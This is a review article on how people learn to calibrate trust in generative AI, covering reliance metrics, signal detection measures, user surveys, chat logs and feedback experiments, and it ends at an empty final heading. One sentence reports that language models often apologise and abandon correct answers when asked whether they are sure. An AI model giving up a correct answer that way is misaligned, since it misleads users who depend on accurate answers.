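# Learning when to trust generative AI: research on trust calibration, teaching and transfer

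## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

Generative AI systems, including the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots, produce text, code and images. Much of their output is right, but some is wrong, and the wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as the right ones. Users have to decide whether to accept each answer. A person's trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is on the task. Researchers who study trust calibration examine how close people come to that match and whether practice or teaching can bring them closer. The field's concepts and most of its measures come from older research on how pilots, ships' crews and plant operators work with automatic equipment.

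### Trust and reliance

Operators can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) describes how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, so that the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. It also cites paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley had named these failures misuse and disuse in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. One form of it is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Disuse is neglecting automation, commonly because of too many false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for designers and managers automating a job without regard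 for the people left to supervise it. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so from the start the field did not blame only the operator.

Lee and See's main conceptual step was to separate trust from reliance. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of using what the system offers. Beliefs about the system shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on it, but the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may use a system they doubt because the workload is too heavy to manage without it.

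Recent data support separating stated trust from behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment on AI advice that compared how far participants said they would rely on the system with how often they followed it. The correlation was 0.43, and stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies and found only one that deliberately exposed people to AI errors and then observed their behaviour. In that study, trust ratings fell after the errors, and reliance fell by less. Six studies are a small base, but the results still indicate that a trust questionnaire cannot replace a record of what people accepted and rejected.

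Lee and See then described appropriate trust in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity, which later writers often treat as one property. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the system's capability overall. Overtrust, which exceeds capability, leads to misuse, while distrust, which falls short of it, leads to disuse. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity can be functional or temporal. With high functional specificity, a person trusts one function of a system more than another because it works better. With high temporal specificity, their trust changes from moment to moment as the system's capability changes.

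Suppose a chatbot is right 98% of the time when it summarises a page and 62% of the time when it names sources, and a user gives it equal amounts of both kinds of work. A user who expects it to be right 80% of the time is well calibrated on average, but will still check too many summaries and too few citations. Lee and See's original model included this distinction between knowing the average and knowing the particular case. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) later extended the model to the false statements that language models produce.

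### Over-reliance, under-reliance and the two ratios

Experiments measure over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepts, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers that a person rejects. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones.

These counts have a weakness. If a participant already believed the answer that the AI then gave, "accepting" it shows agreement and nothing more. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, dealt with this by asking for an answer before the advice appears and again afterwards. With right and wrong as the only possibilities, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can combine in eight ways. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the AI merely confirms what the person thought, and build two ratios from the rest:

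- Relative AI reliance = cases in which a person who was wrong switches to correct advice ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong and the advice correct.
- Relative self-reliance = cases in which a person who was right resists wrong advice ÷ all cases in which the person was right and the advice wrong.

Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each. To test the measure, the same team asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a conventional text classifier. The classifier was 86% accurate, but the team chose 16 reviews on which it was right exactly half the time, so that every participant would see plenty of wrong advice. Among people who saw only the AI's prediction, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. A second group also saw the words that had most influenced the prediction. Their relative AI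 reliance was 38.9% and their relative self-reliance was 69.5%, while their average trust rating (4.40 on a seven-point scale) was almost the same as the first group's (4.45).

Researchers have not settled on these ratios. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. Sixteen reported the accuracy of the final decision, 13 over-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance, nine relative self-reliance and eight under-reliance. More experiments therefore measured how often users accepted wrong answers than how often they rejected right ones. Readers who look only at over-reliance may mistake a user who is more suspicious of every answer for one with better judgement. The same term can also mean different things in different papers. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), a Microsoft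 synthesis of about 50 papers, uses Schemmer's term "correct AI reliance" for all agreement with right answers, including answers the user already had.

### Discrimination and response bias

Even the two ratios need to be read together, and signal detection theory provides a way to do so. The theory describes an observer who has to report, from noisy evidence, whether a signal is present. The reports depend on how well the observer's evidence separates signal from noise and, separately, on how much evidence the observer demands before saying yes. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI advice, treating acceptance of correct advice as a hit and acceptance of wrong advice as a false alarm. Discrimination is the ability to tell right advice from wrong, and response bias is a general readiness to accept or reject advice, whether it is right or wrong.

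*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas. With H for the hit rate, FA for the false-alarm rate, and z for the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The first quantity, d′, measures discrimination and is zero when a person accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The second, c, measures bias and is positive for someone reluctant to accept advice and negative for someone inclined to accept it.

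The hotel-review results look different in this light. Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice and overrule it. But on a question with two possible answers, a person who fails to resist wrong advice has switched to it. Participants without explanations therefore switched in about 28% of the cases where switching was a mistake and in about 30% of the cases where it was a correction. That is a d′ of roughly 0.04. They hardly told good advice from bad; mostly they kept their first answer. With the highlighted words the figures were 31% and 39%, a d′ of about 0.23, which is a little discrimination where there had been almost none. (These are group averages, and they cover only the cases in which person and AI disagreed.)

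A much larger body of data shows the same reluctance. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on topics including skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes and online reviews. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, the person adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, the person gave up their own correct answer 20% of the time. Discrimination was above zero but poor, with a d′ of about 0.4. Berger and colleagues conclude that people don't separate good advice from bad well enough and also take too little advice overall.

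Measuring the two quantities separately can also show when an apparent improvement is only greater acceptance of advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance, so people took more advice, both good and bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants did not override wrong advice more often (37.7% of the time with explanations, 40.0% without). This combined rate rises whenever people accept more advice from an adviser that is mostly right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), showing users the model's reasoning, or an argument for its answer, made them more likely to judge the answer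 correct, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones only when they saw arguments both for and against the answer.

### An example with 100 answers

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user working alone would get half of those 80 right, and half of the 20 the AI gets wrong. Whenever the user rejects the AI's answer, they give their own instead.

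| What the user does | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Rejects 30% at random | 56 | 14 | 70% | 30% | 71 |
| Rejects 12 wrong and 4 right | 76 | 8 | 40% | 5% | 84 |

The user who rejects 30% of the AI's answers at random turns down 24 right answers and 6 wrong ones, then answers those 30 questions alone and gets 15 right, for a total of 56 + 15 = 71. Over-reliance has dropped from 100% to 70%, which would count as a success in a study that measured nothing else, but the user gets nine fewer questions right than by accepting everything. This is blanket scepticism, in which the user rejects more output of every kind without being better able to tell which is wrong, and its d′ is zero. The selective user in the last row keeps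 76 right answers and adds 8 from 16 questions worked alone, for a total of 84 and a d′ of about 1.9. The selective user also accepts more of the AI's answers, 84 compared with 70.

If the user rejects *w* wrong answers and *r* right ones, the final score is 80 + (*w* − *r*)/2, so rejecting answers raises the score only when the user rejects more wrong answers than right ones. Since right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one, the user has to reject wrong answers at more than four times the rate of right ones. Someone who rejects 12 of the 20 wrong answers (60%) and 16 of the 80 right ones (20%) can partly tell them apart, but still ends with 78, below the 80 they would get by accepting everything. The more accurate the AI, the better the user must be at telling right answers from wrong ones to improve the score, and with an AI that is right 95 times in 100, the user has to reject wrong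 answers at more than nineteen times the rate of right ones.

When a person with AI advice does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have relied on the AI too little. Yet most errors in such studies are wrong AI answers that the person accepted, which is usually defined as relying too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) resolves this contradiction by dividing the loss into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases.

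The figures above can illustrate a simplified version of their calculation. Someone who knew exactly which answers were wrong would reject those 20, get half of them right alone, and finish with 90. If forced to reject 30 answers, the same person would finish with 85. The random rejecter's 71 is therefore 5 short because of the number of rejections and a further 14 short because of which answers were rejected. The user who accepts everything falls 10 short, entirely because of the overall level of reliance. (The full framework compares users with the best anyone could do with the information on the screen, which is a fairer standard than perfect knowledge.) The two kinds of shortfall call for different teaching. Telling people how accurate the AI is may correct their level of reliance, but it doesn't show them which answers are wrong.

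Users can learn to tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones only to the extent that its errors follow a pattern. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person can learn, from random ones, which do not. If all of an AI's errors were random, the best policy would be to follow it always or never, depending on whether it or the user was more accurate on average. AI models' own confidence scores suggest that the signs of an error may be weak. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a typical score ranks a right answer above a wrong one about 71% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Using a score of that quality to cut an error rate from 25% to 5% would mean discarding 52% of the valid answers.

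### What changes with generative AI

All of these measures depend on someone knowing the right answer and on each piece of output being wholly right or wholly wrong. Passi and colleagues point out that generative AI often meets neither condition. A model asked for a legal memo may get the structure and the law right but invent one citation. A careful lawyer keeps the memo and deletes the citation, which is neither accepting nor rejecting the output as a whole.

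The two-answer procedure also has limits. It requires users to give their own answer first, but many people turn to a chatbot because they do not have one. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that users do not make their decision at a single point in a conversation. A suggestion in the second exchange may shape what the user asks in the fifth, and by the end nobody can tell which ideas came from whom. They propose tracking how much a user adopts from turn to turn, measuring how far the final text differs from the user's draft and from the model's output, and recording whether the user opened a source. They also propose planting errors in controlled studies and plotting how often people rely on an answer against how often such answers are correct. Planting errors is the closest of these proposals to the older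 measures, because the experimenter knows what is wrong.

Fluent wording makes it harder for users to judge whether a reply is accurate. Passi and colleagues report that people take a reply's length, polish and speed as signs of accuracy, and are less inclined to check a reply the longer it is. Asking the model whether it is sure works badly as a test, because language models often apologise and abandon correct answers. Ibrahim and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as models improve, because their errors will be more convincing as well as rarer.

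Generative AI also has a wide range of uses. A clinician who works with one diagnostic aid can learn how it performs on one kind of case. A chatbot can draft emails, explain tax rules and debug code within the same hour, with a different error rate for each, so the functional specificity that Lee and See asked for has to cover far more functions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies personal and moral advice, where there may be no objectively correct answer against which to judge reliance. For such uses, Ibrahim and colleagues would judge the outcome instead of the output. They would call it over-reliance if a person relied on the model and did not get the result they wanted, which might not be known until weeks later.

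Measuring reliance by outcomes can penalize a sensible decision that turns out badly. Passi and colleagues discuss a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI when it happens to be wrong, an outcome-graded measure records a failure, while a strategy-graded measure records a success because the AI was more likely to be right. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) quantifies the difference using an AI whose answers are correct 80% of the time, partly correct 10% and wrong 10%. If accepting a wrong answer counts as 1 and a partly correct one as ½, a user with perfectly accurate beliefs, for whom accepting without checking is the best choice, still has an expected over-reliance of 0.15. Zero over-reliance is therefore the wrong target for a training course, unless checking takes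 no time or effort.

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, depart furthest from measuring trust by counts. They argue that behaviour shows whether reliance matched correctness but not whether the user had good grounds for it. One person may accept a correct answer after looking at the evidence, while another accepts it because the interface looks authoritative. In their framework, reliance is warranted only if the system makes the limits of its competence plain, lets the user inspect and contest the basis of a claim, and treats users and affected communities as people whose own knowledge counts. The framework is a set of principles without a scoring method, so it cannot be used to measure the results of a teaching trial. It does identify a problem the ratios miss, because a user who is right for poor reasons today has no protection when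 the system changes. It also places the burden largely on the system, whereas most training research places it on the user.

For all these objections, questions with known answers remain the only setting in which anyone can compute over-reliance, under-reliance and d′ with confidence.

### What would show that calibration can be taught

Evidence that training improved calibration must show, at minimum, that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They should reject more wrong answers while accepting at least as many right ones as before, or accept more right answers while rejecting at least as many wrong ones. A fall in over-reliance alone is not enough. The test therefore has to include right answers as well as wrong ones, because someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score on a set made up only of planted errors. It also needs enough wrong answers to measure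 how people respond to them, which is why experimenters often make their AI less reliable than the real one, as in the hotel-review study. But participants who adjust to an adviser that is wrong half the time have learned to rely on it less than they should rely on the actual system.

Subject knowledge also makes calibration harder to measure. Berger and colleagues found that people who did well on a task by themselves also did well with AI advice. Someone who has just learned more chemistry will spot more chemical errors in a chatbot's answer without having learned anything about chatbots. A trial that claims to teach calibration should therefore measure how well people do without AI, before and after the teaching.

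Gains from training must also last. A gain measured minutes after a lesson may only show that the lesson is fresh in mind, and a gain that disappears once a warning leaves the screen was due to the warning. Raees and Papangelis note that most experiments score each interaction by fixed measures and seldom follow how reliance develops. The most demanding test is transfer of skill, meaning better discrimination on a task or an AI system that was not part of the training. Transfer of skill is easy to confuse with carry-over of belief, in which an expectation formed about one system affects how a person judges the next. For example, a person who has seen one chatbot invent references may distrust every chatbot afterwards, which shifts c on the new system without changing d′.

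Researchers differ over what sort of thing a person would be learning, and the tests above can help to decide between them.

Calibration can be seen as a general skill. Raees and Papangelis adopt Schemmer's later definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly, which makes it a property of the person. Advocates of AI literacy, which means knowing how AI systems work and fail and being skilled at using and checking them, build on the same idea. They argue that people who understand the technology and have good checking habits can better decide when to use its output. If they are right, training people on one chatbot should also make them better at telling correct from incorrect advice on another.

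On a second view, people need knowledge of a particular tool. Passi and colleagues stress correct mental models, meaning a user's picture of what a given system does well and badly, because under a strategy-graded standard the right choice depends on whether this AI will outperform this user on this task. Schemmer's point about systematic errors also supports this view, since patterns of error are specific to a system. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest giving the public simple reports of how a model can be expected to behave. Such knowledge could produce large gains in discrimination that last as long as the tool stays the same. It would probably help little with a different tool, and a new version of the same model might undo the gains.

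The remaining position is that reliance depends mainly on design and feedback. Fike and colleagues call for calibration-aligned design, with displays of uncertainty and prompts to reconsider after an error. Ibrahim and colleagues support education but expect diminishing returns from it where the product encourages over-reliance. Feedback matters because users who never find out which answers were wrong have little to learn from. Biswas adds the influence of other people. In a simulation of 400 users, harder tasks and weaker AI raised over-reliance, and it rose again, from about 0.30 to 0.51, when users could see their peers accepting answers unchecked. Making the peers' checking visible reversed the effect. Because the simulated users follow assumed rules, the result shows that over-reliance can spread this way, but not how often it does.

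Berger and colleagues remove the need to evaluate advice. In their procedure, a person and an AI answer separately, and a second person, who sees neither answer, settles any disagreement. In calculations from the ten datasets, this beat the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises and a person decides, by about 4.5 percentage points on average, but it required a second opinion in 22% to 49% of cases. If design matters most, people should do better while a good arrangement is in place and fall back when it is removed, however well they were taught.

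## What surveys, interviews and records of use show

People who use chatbots form habits of trusting and checking the answers without any training. Researchers have studied these habits by asking users about them and by reading logs of their conversations. Hossain (2026) interviewed 14 undergraduates for *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, and all of them had encountered fabricated citations. Students in the study had learned to check mainly by trial and error, seldom through formal teaching.

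### How users say they adjust

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reports an open-ended online survey of 192 people, almost all in Germany and Switzerland, who answered in December 2024 and January 2025. About a quarter were students, and 79% used an LLM daily or weekly. Five had never used one and only explained why they hadn't. Of the other 187, 68% said they had encountered a hallucination (false output that sounds plausible), 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure.

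About half of the participants (49%) reported no change in their trust, 20% a small loss and 31% a large one. Some of those who reported a large loss lost their trust during the survey, which showed them an example of a hallucination. A few participants went back to search engines or used the chatbot only for supporting work, while others used it as much as before but more cautiously. Most said they verified the chatbot's answers, either always (38%) or selectively (51%), and 11% said they never did. A quarter based the decision on the consequences of an error, so they checked material for a university essay or for work but not answers to casual questions.

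The paper describes this as calibrated trust because most participants neither accepted everything nor gave up on the tool. They adjusted their trust according to their experience, their knowledge of the subject and how serious a mistake would be. The paper presents this adjustment as a loop in which a user approaches a task with an expectation, decides whether to trust, acts, judges the result and carries that judgement into the next task.

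The survey did not measure how well the chatbot performed, though, so it cannot show calibration in Lee and See's sense. One participant reported 100% trust when an error would be harmless and 70–80% when the answer had to be right, but a chatbot's accuracy doesn't depend on how much the user cares about the answer. Checking more carefully when more is at stake is sensible, but a person can do it without any idea which answers are wrong.

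The loop also depends on users noticing errors. Of the participants who had encountered hallucinations, 58% said they recognised them by the poor quality of the content, and a few relied on intuition or common sense. They may have missed errors in well-written content, and so could not have reported them. Some participants also contradicted themselves, saying that they verified everything and then that they relied on the chatbot's summaries without checking them.

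Other surveys give very different rates of checking. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent users, mostly students in computing and engineering, and 67% said they double-checked chatbot information before acting on it. While 68% said they always verified facts and 52% numbers, only 37% always verified creative ideas. The hallucination paper cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. The samples and questions differ too much for either survey's results to describe users in general.

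Pyae found no detectable link between how much people trust a chatbot and how much they check it (a correlation of 0.01), although with one question on each and a modest sample, the result rules out only a moderate or strong one. In an experiment with 26 participants, *PaperTrail* (2026) compared a standard interface with one that set out the evidence behind a model's claims. Participants trusted the model less with the second interface, but their reliance on it did not change detectably, perhaps partly because several had little time to edit the answers.

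### Scores for self-assessed calibration

Two questionnaire studies from 2026 scored calibration itself. In one of them, *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) asked 342 AI users in South Korea to think of one AI system they had used and rate whether their trust matched its performance and whether they could judge when to trust it. Those who trusted the system more rated themselves as better calibrated (a correlation of 0.63), and those who rated themselves as better calibrated said they relied on it more (0.60).

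The first correlation is a reason for caution, because a true measure of calibration need not rise with trust. Someone who rightly distrusts a poor system is as well calibrated as someone who rightly trusts a good one. Rehman accepts that people who trust a system may just feel confident in that trust, even when it is excessive. The second correlation is also flawed, because one of the three calibration statements, "I rely on the system appropriately", overlaps with the reliance it was supposed to predict.

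For *Trust calibration and perceived developmental gains in university students' collaboration*, Bu and Li (2026) interviewed 38 Chinese undergraduates who regularly used generative AI, then built a questionnaire from their accounts and gave it to 642 students. Trust calibration correlated at 0.48 with "perceived transfer gains", the students' sense that working with AI had improved their judgement, reflection and use of strategies on other tasks. In the statistical model, slightly more of this link was indirect, through what students said they did (such as asking again, comparing versions, checking and rewriting), than direct.

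One student said in an interview, "After checking AI so many times, I notice weak claims faster", and mentioned articles and classmates' drafts as well as chatbot output. If true, this is an example of skill transfer. But Bu and Li had no test of performance, such as asking students to sort strong claims from weak ones, so they kept the word "perceived" in the name of their measure.

The two studies also use the same term for different things. The Korean statements measure confidence in one's own trust. The Chinese ones cover adjusting trust to the task, knowing AI's limits and not assuming that fluent answers are correct. A student who doubts every answer could score higher by agreeing with the statements about limits and fluency.

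Neither questionnaire can show whether anyone relied on the AI correctly, because that depends on whether the AI was right and what the user then did. The random rejecter and the selective user in the earlier example could both sincerely agree that they knew when to trust the AI. A one-time survey also can't show which came first. Good judgement about AI may have led to the Chinese students' gains, or students who felt they had gained may have concluded that their judgement was good. When the same person rates everything in one sitting, a generally positive attitude can also raise all the ratings. In classroom research covered later, questionnaire scores did not predict pupils' behaviour.

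### What people do in recorded conversations

Conversation logs avoid the problem of self-report. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, from two collections of real conversations. In about three-quarters of these pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model classified those responses as checking (asking for a source, a reason or confirmation), challenging (disputing the answer or offering a correction) or accepting (carrying on without visibly doing either). Users checked or challenged in 28.7% of cases.

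The 28.7% is well below the 67% of Pyae's respondents who said they double-checked, but the figures are compatible. Pyae counted people who reported a habit of checking, while Biswas and Lin counted individual replies. A user who verified an answer in another browser tab and then carried on would also appear in the logs as accepting it. The 28.7% is approximate, too. One human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the model's labels for checking and challenging, but nobody measured how many such replies the model had missed.

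The records help explain why it is hard to check answers inside a chat. Answers mentioned research, reports or experts in 31.9% of cases, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. Users who questioned one reply also seemed more likely to question the next, but this pattern became far weaker once the analysis allowed for differences between conversations. The records therefore provide little evidence that catching a doubtful answer makes people more watchful for the rest of a conversation. They also don't show whether the answers were correct, so users may have been right or wrong to question them.

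### A field study that scored the answers

*Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports both whether the AI was right and what students did. In autumn 2023, students in a peer-learning programme at a US university spent half an hour working on science, mathematics and economics quizzes with GPT-4 instead of their usual human partners. The data cover 182 students and 315 conversations, each about one quiz problem.

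Each conversation received four yes-or-no labels: whether ChatGPT's replies were factually correct, whether they addressed the student's question, whether the student followed them, and whether the student's final answer was right. The scheme counted wrong replies as irrelevant, so only twelve combinations were possible. Unlike the two-ratio method, it doesn't need a first answer from the student.

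| ChatGPT's replies | Followed, final answer right | Followed, final answer wrong | Not followed, final answer right | Not followed, final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 65 (appropriate reliance) | 66 (failed application) | 35 (independent success) | 46 (inappropriate self-reliance) | 212 |
| Correct but irrelevant | 1 (semi-dependent) | 1 (inappropriate reliance) | 6 (self-corrected success) | 39 (unguided failure) | 47 |
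| Wrong | 17 (serendipitous success) | 13 (inappropriate reliance) | 9 (self-corrected success) | 17 (total failure) | 56 |

Students ignored good advice from ChatGPT and failed in 46 cases, and followed bad advice and failed in 13. Zheng and colleagues conclude from this that students did not rely on ChatGPT too much. But ChatGPT gave far more good advice than bad, so students had more chances to make the first mistake. They made the two mistakes at almost the same rate, in 22% of the 212 conversations where ChatGPT was correct and relevant and 23% of the 56 where it was wrong.

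The measures used earlier count all the advice students followed, whatever their final answer. Students ignored correct, relevant advice in 81 of 212 conversations, an under-reliance of 38%, and followed wrong advice in 30 of 56, an over-reliance of 54%. They therefore followed good advice 62% of the time, 8 percentage points more often than bad advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.2. With only 56 cases of wrong advice, this gap could easily be due to chance.

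The largest category, failed application, has little to do with misplaced trust. In one example, two students asked for the formula relating heat to entropy and received the right one. One divided by 293 and solved the problem correctly, but the other divided by 20, apparently using degrees Celsius where the formula needs kelvins. Both were right to accept the formula, but the second student made a physics mistake in using it.

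The correctness labels also call for caution. Students who followed "wrong" advice still reached the right answer in 17 of 30 cases, slightly more often than those who followed correct and relevant advice (65 of 131). This is probably because a single false or contradictory statement was enough to mark a whole conversation as wrong, even if the conversation also contained the solution. Another model, GPT-4o, assigned all the labels except the final grade. In a check of fewer than 30 conversations, it matched human judgements more than 85% of the time. The students were also new to ChatGPT, so their rates are a poor guide to what experienced users do with current models.

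### Styles of reliance and AI literacy

How often students use AI is also a poor guide to how they use it. Hossain identified four types of reliance on AI in academic writing from a questionnaire given to 382 undergraduates at a US public university. Strategic users (34%) use AI deliberately and check its output. Instrumental users (31%) give it limited tasks such as rephrasing sentences, and dialogic users (30%) develop ideas with it over several rounds. Dependent users (4.5%) let AI do the writing and revise little.

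Students who rated their AI literacy higher were much less likely to be Dependent than Strategic, though only 17 students were Dependent. The two scales also overlap, because students' agreement that they could detect errors in AI text counted towards literacy, and their agreement that they verified its facts counted towards Strategic reliance.

Students who relied more heavily on AI reported greater gains in originality, and the increase was steeper among those with high AI literacy. Their reported gains were 1.28 points higher for each additional point of reliance on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.02 points among students with low literacy. The difference was statistically significant but explained less than 1% of the variation. Literacy made no detectable difference to the link between reliance and perceived gains in quality, critical thinking or confidence in writing.

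These gains are hard to interpret because every outcome item began "I use generative AI tools to", so a student who wrote an excellent essay with little help from AI would score low. Strategic users averaged 2.37 out of 7 for quality, while Dependent users averaged 5.24. Hossain treats this difference as a fault in the measure rather than evidence that dependence improves writing. The originality result may mean that AI-literate students use AI more creatively, or only that they give it more credit. Later evidence of overconfidence among AI-literate users makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

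The questionnaire may have undercounted Dependent users, whom it put at 4.5%, because interviewees tended to attribute dependent use to other students or to their own past. In addition, 13% of those who answered an open question refused to use AI on principle, but their questionnaire scores made them look like Strategic users who use it sparingly.

Surveys and logs can show what people believe about their own trust and how often they visibly question an answer. They also suggest that people may learn when to trust AI as they use it. Some of Hossain's students described moving from dependent to strategic use over several semesters, and Bu and Li's interviewee described getting faster at spotting weak claims. Only the quiz study could have detected such learning in behaviour, but it followed students through only about three problems. Three students went from one appropriate use to another,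 and four went from an appropriate use to a failed application. Those numbers are too small to show whether anyone learned to tell when to trust an answer.

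## Experiments on learning from feedback

In an experiment, researchers can follow the same person through many decisions and reveal the correct answer after each one, which is called ground-truth feedback. With this feedback, people adjust to an AI within minutes. Some learn how much to rely on it overall, and others learn which of its answers to accept, depending on what they can see during the task.

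### Learning to read a confidence score

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to interpret an AI's stated confidence when it is misleading. Each of 200 online participants completed 50 trials in about nine minutes. In each trial, they watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI had picked as the most numerous and how confident it was, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They judged whether the AI was correct, and the screen immediately showed whether their judgement was right. Each right judgement earned one cent.

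Li and Steyvers used equal numbers of dots in each colour, so looking at the dots didn't help. They also set the AI's accuracy at 50%, so a participant who always accepted or always rejected its answers would be right half the time. Only the confidence score indicated whether the AI was right, and the relationship between confidence and correctness differed between four groups. In every group, someone who knew that relationship could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time.

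| Group | Best rule for accepting the AI's answer | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Confidence above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident AI | Confidence above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident AI | Confidence above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Confidence below 50% | 42% | 69% |

These gains came from better discrimination between right and wrong answers. In the standard group, participants at first accepted 72% of the AI's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. By the end, they accepted 90% and 18%. This raised d′ from about 0.6 to 2.2, while c, the measure of general reluctance, hardly changed. Participants in the reversed group began worse than chance, accepting 51% of right answers and 68% of wrong ones, because they took high confidence as a sign that an answer was right. By the end, they accepted 73% of right answers and 35% of wrong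 ones.

### How the learning model works

Li and Steyvers explain these results with a model in which a person turns the AI's stated confidence into their own estimate of how likely it is to be right. The model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has log-odds of 1.39, and 20% has log-odds of −1.39. If *c* is the stated confidence and *v* is the accuracy the person perceives, then:

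log[*v* / (1 − *v*)] = *b* + *w* × log[*c* / (1 − *c*)]

Baseline trust, *b*, raises or lowers a person's belief in every answer. Confidence sensitivity, *w*, is how much that belief changes with the AI's stated confidence. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the stated confidence at face value. Someone with *w* = 0 ignores it, and someone with a negative *w* believes an answer less when the AI states more confidence.

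After each trial, the person compares what they expected with what happened. The prediction error is δ = *g* − *v*, where *g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Both terms then change in proportion to the error, at learning rates α:

new *b* = *b* + α × δ

new *w* = *w* + α × δ × log[*c* / (1 − *c*)]

This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to explain conditioning in animals. Li and Steyvers estimate that participants started on average with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69, so they gave an answer stated with 50% confidence about a 65% chance of being right. Suppose that the AI gives an answer with 80% confidence and is wrong, and that the learning rate is 0.18 for both terms:

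1. Before the feedback, the person's belief in log-odds is 0.60 + 0.69 × 1.39 = 1.56, which is a probability of about 83%.
2. The prediction error is 0 − 0.83 = −0.83.
3. Baseline trust falls by 0.18 × 0.83 = 0.15, to 0.45.
4. Confidence sensitivity falls by 0.18 × 0.83 × 1.39 = 0.21, to 0.48.
5. Belief in the next answer given at 80% confidence is 0.45 + 0.48 × 1.39 = 1.12 in log-odds, or about 75%.

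The same mistake lowers belief in an answer given at 50% confidence from 65% to 61%, but raises belief in one given at 20% confidence from 41% to 45%, because the score now seems less informative. If the AI had instead been wrong at 20% confidence, *w* would have risen to 0.79, since the low score would have been a valid warning.

In the fitted model, baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 with the underconfident one. Confidence sensitivity rose to between 2.7 and 2.9 in every group except the reversed one. With the overconfident AI, baseline trust changed faster after wrong answers (a learning rate of 0.46) than after right ones (0.29), while with the underconfident AI it changed faster after right answers. The model correctly predicted 75% of individual decisions, compared with 50% for guessing.

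The reversed group's average combines people who learned the rule with people who did not. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if their accuracy over the last 20 trials was 60% or lower, which included 44% of the reversed group and less than 15% of each of the other groups. Those who learned the reversed rule ended with an average *w* of −2.15, while the non-learners ended at 0.01. The non-learners had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not started treating it as a bad one.

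### Learning from an assistant's record

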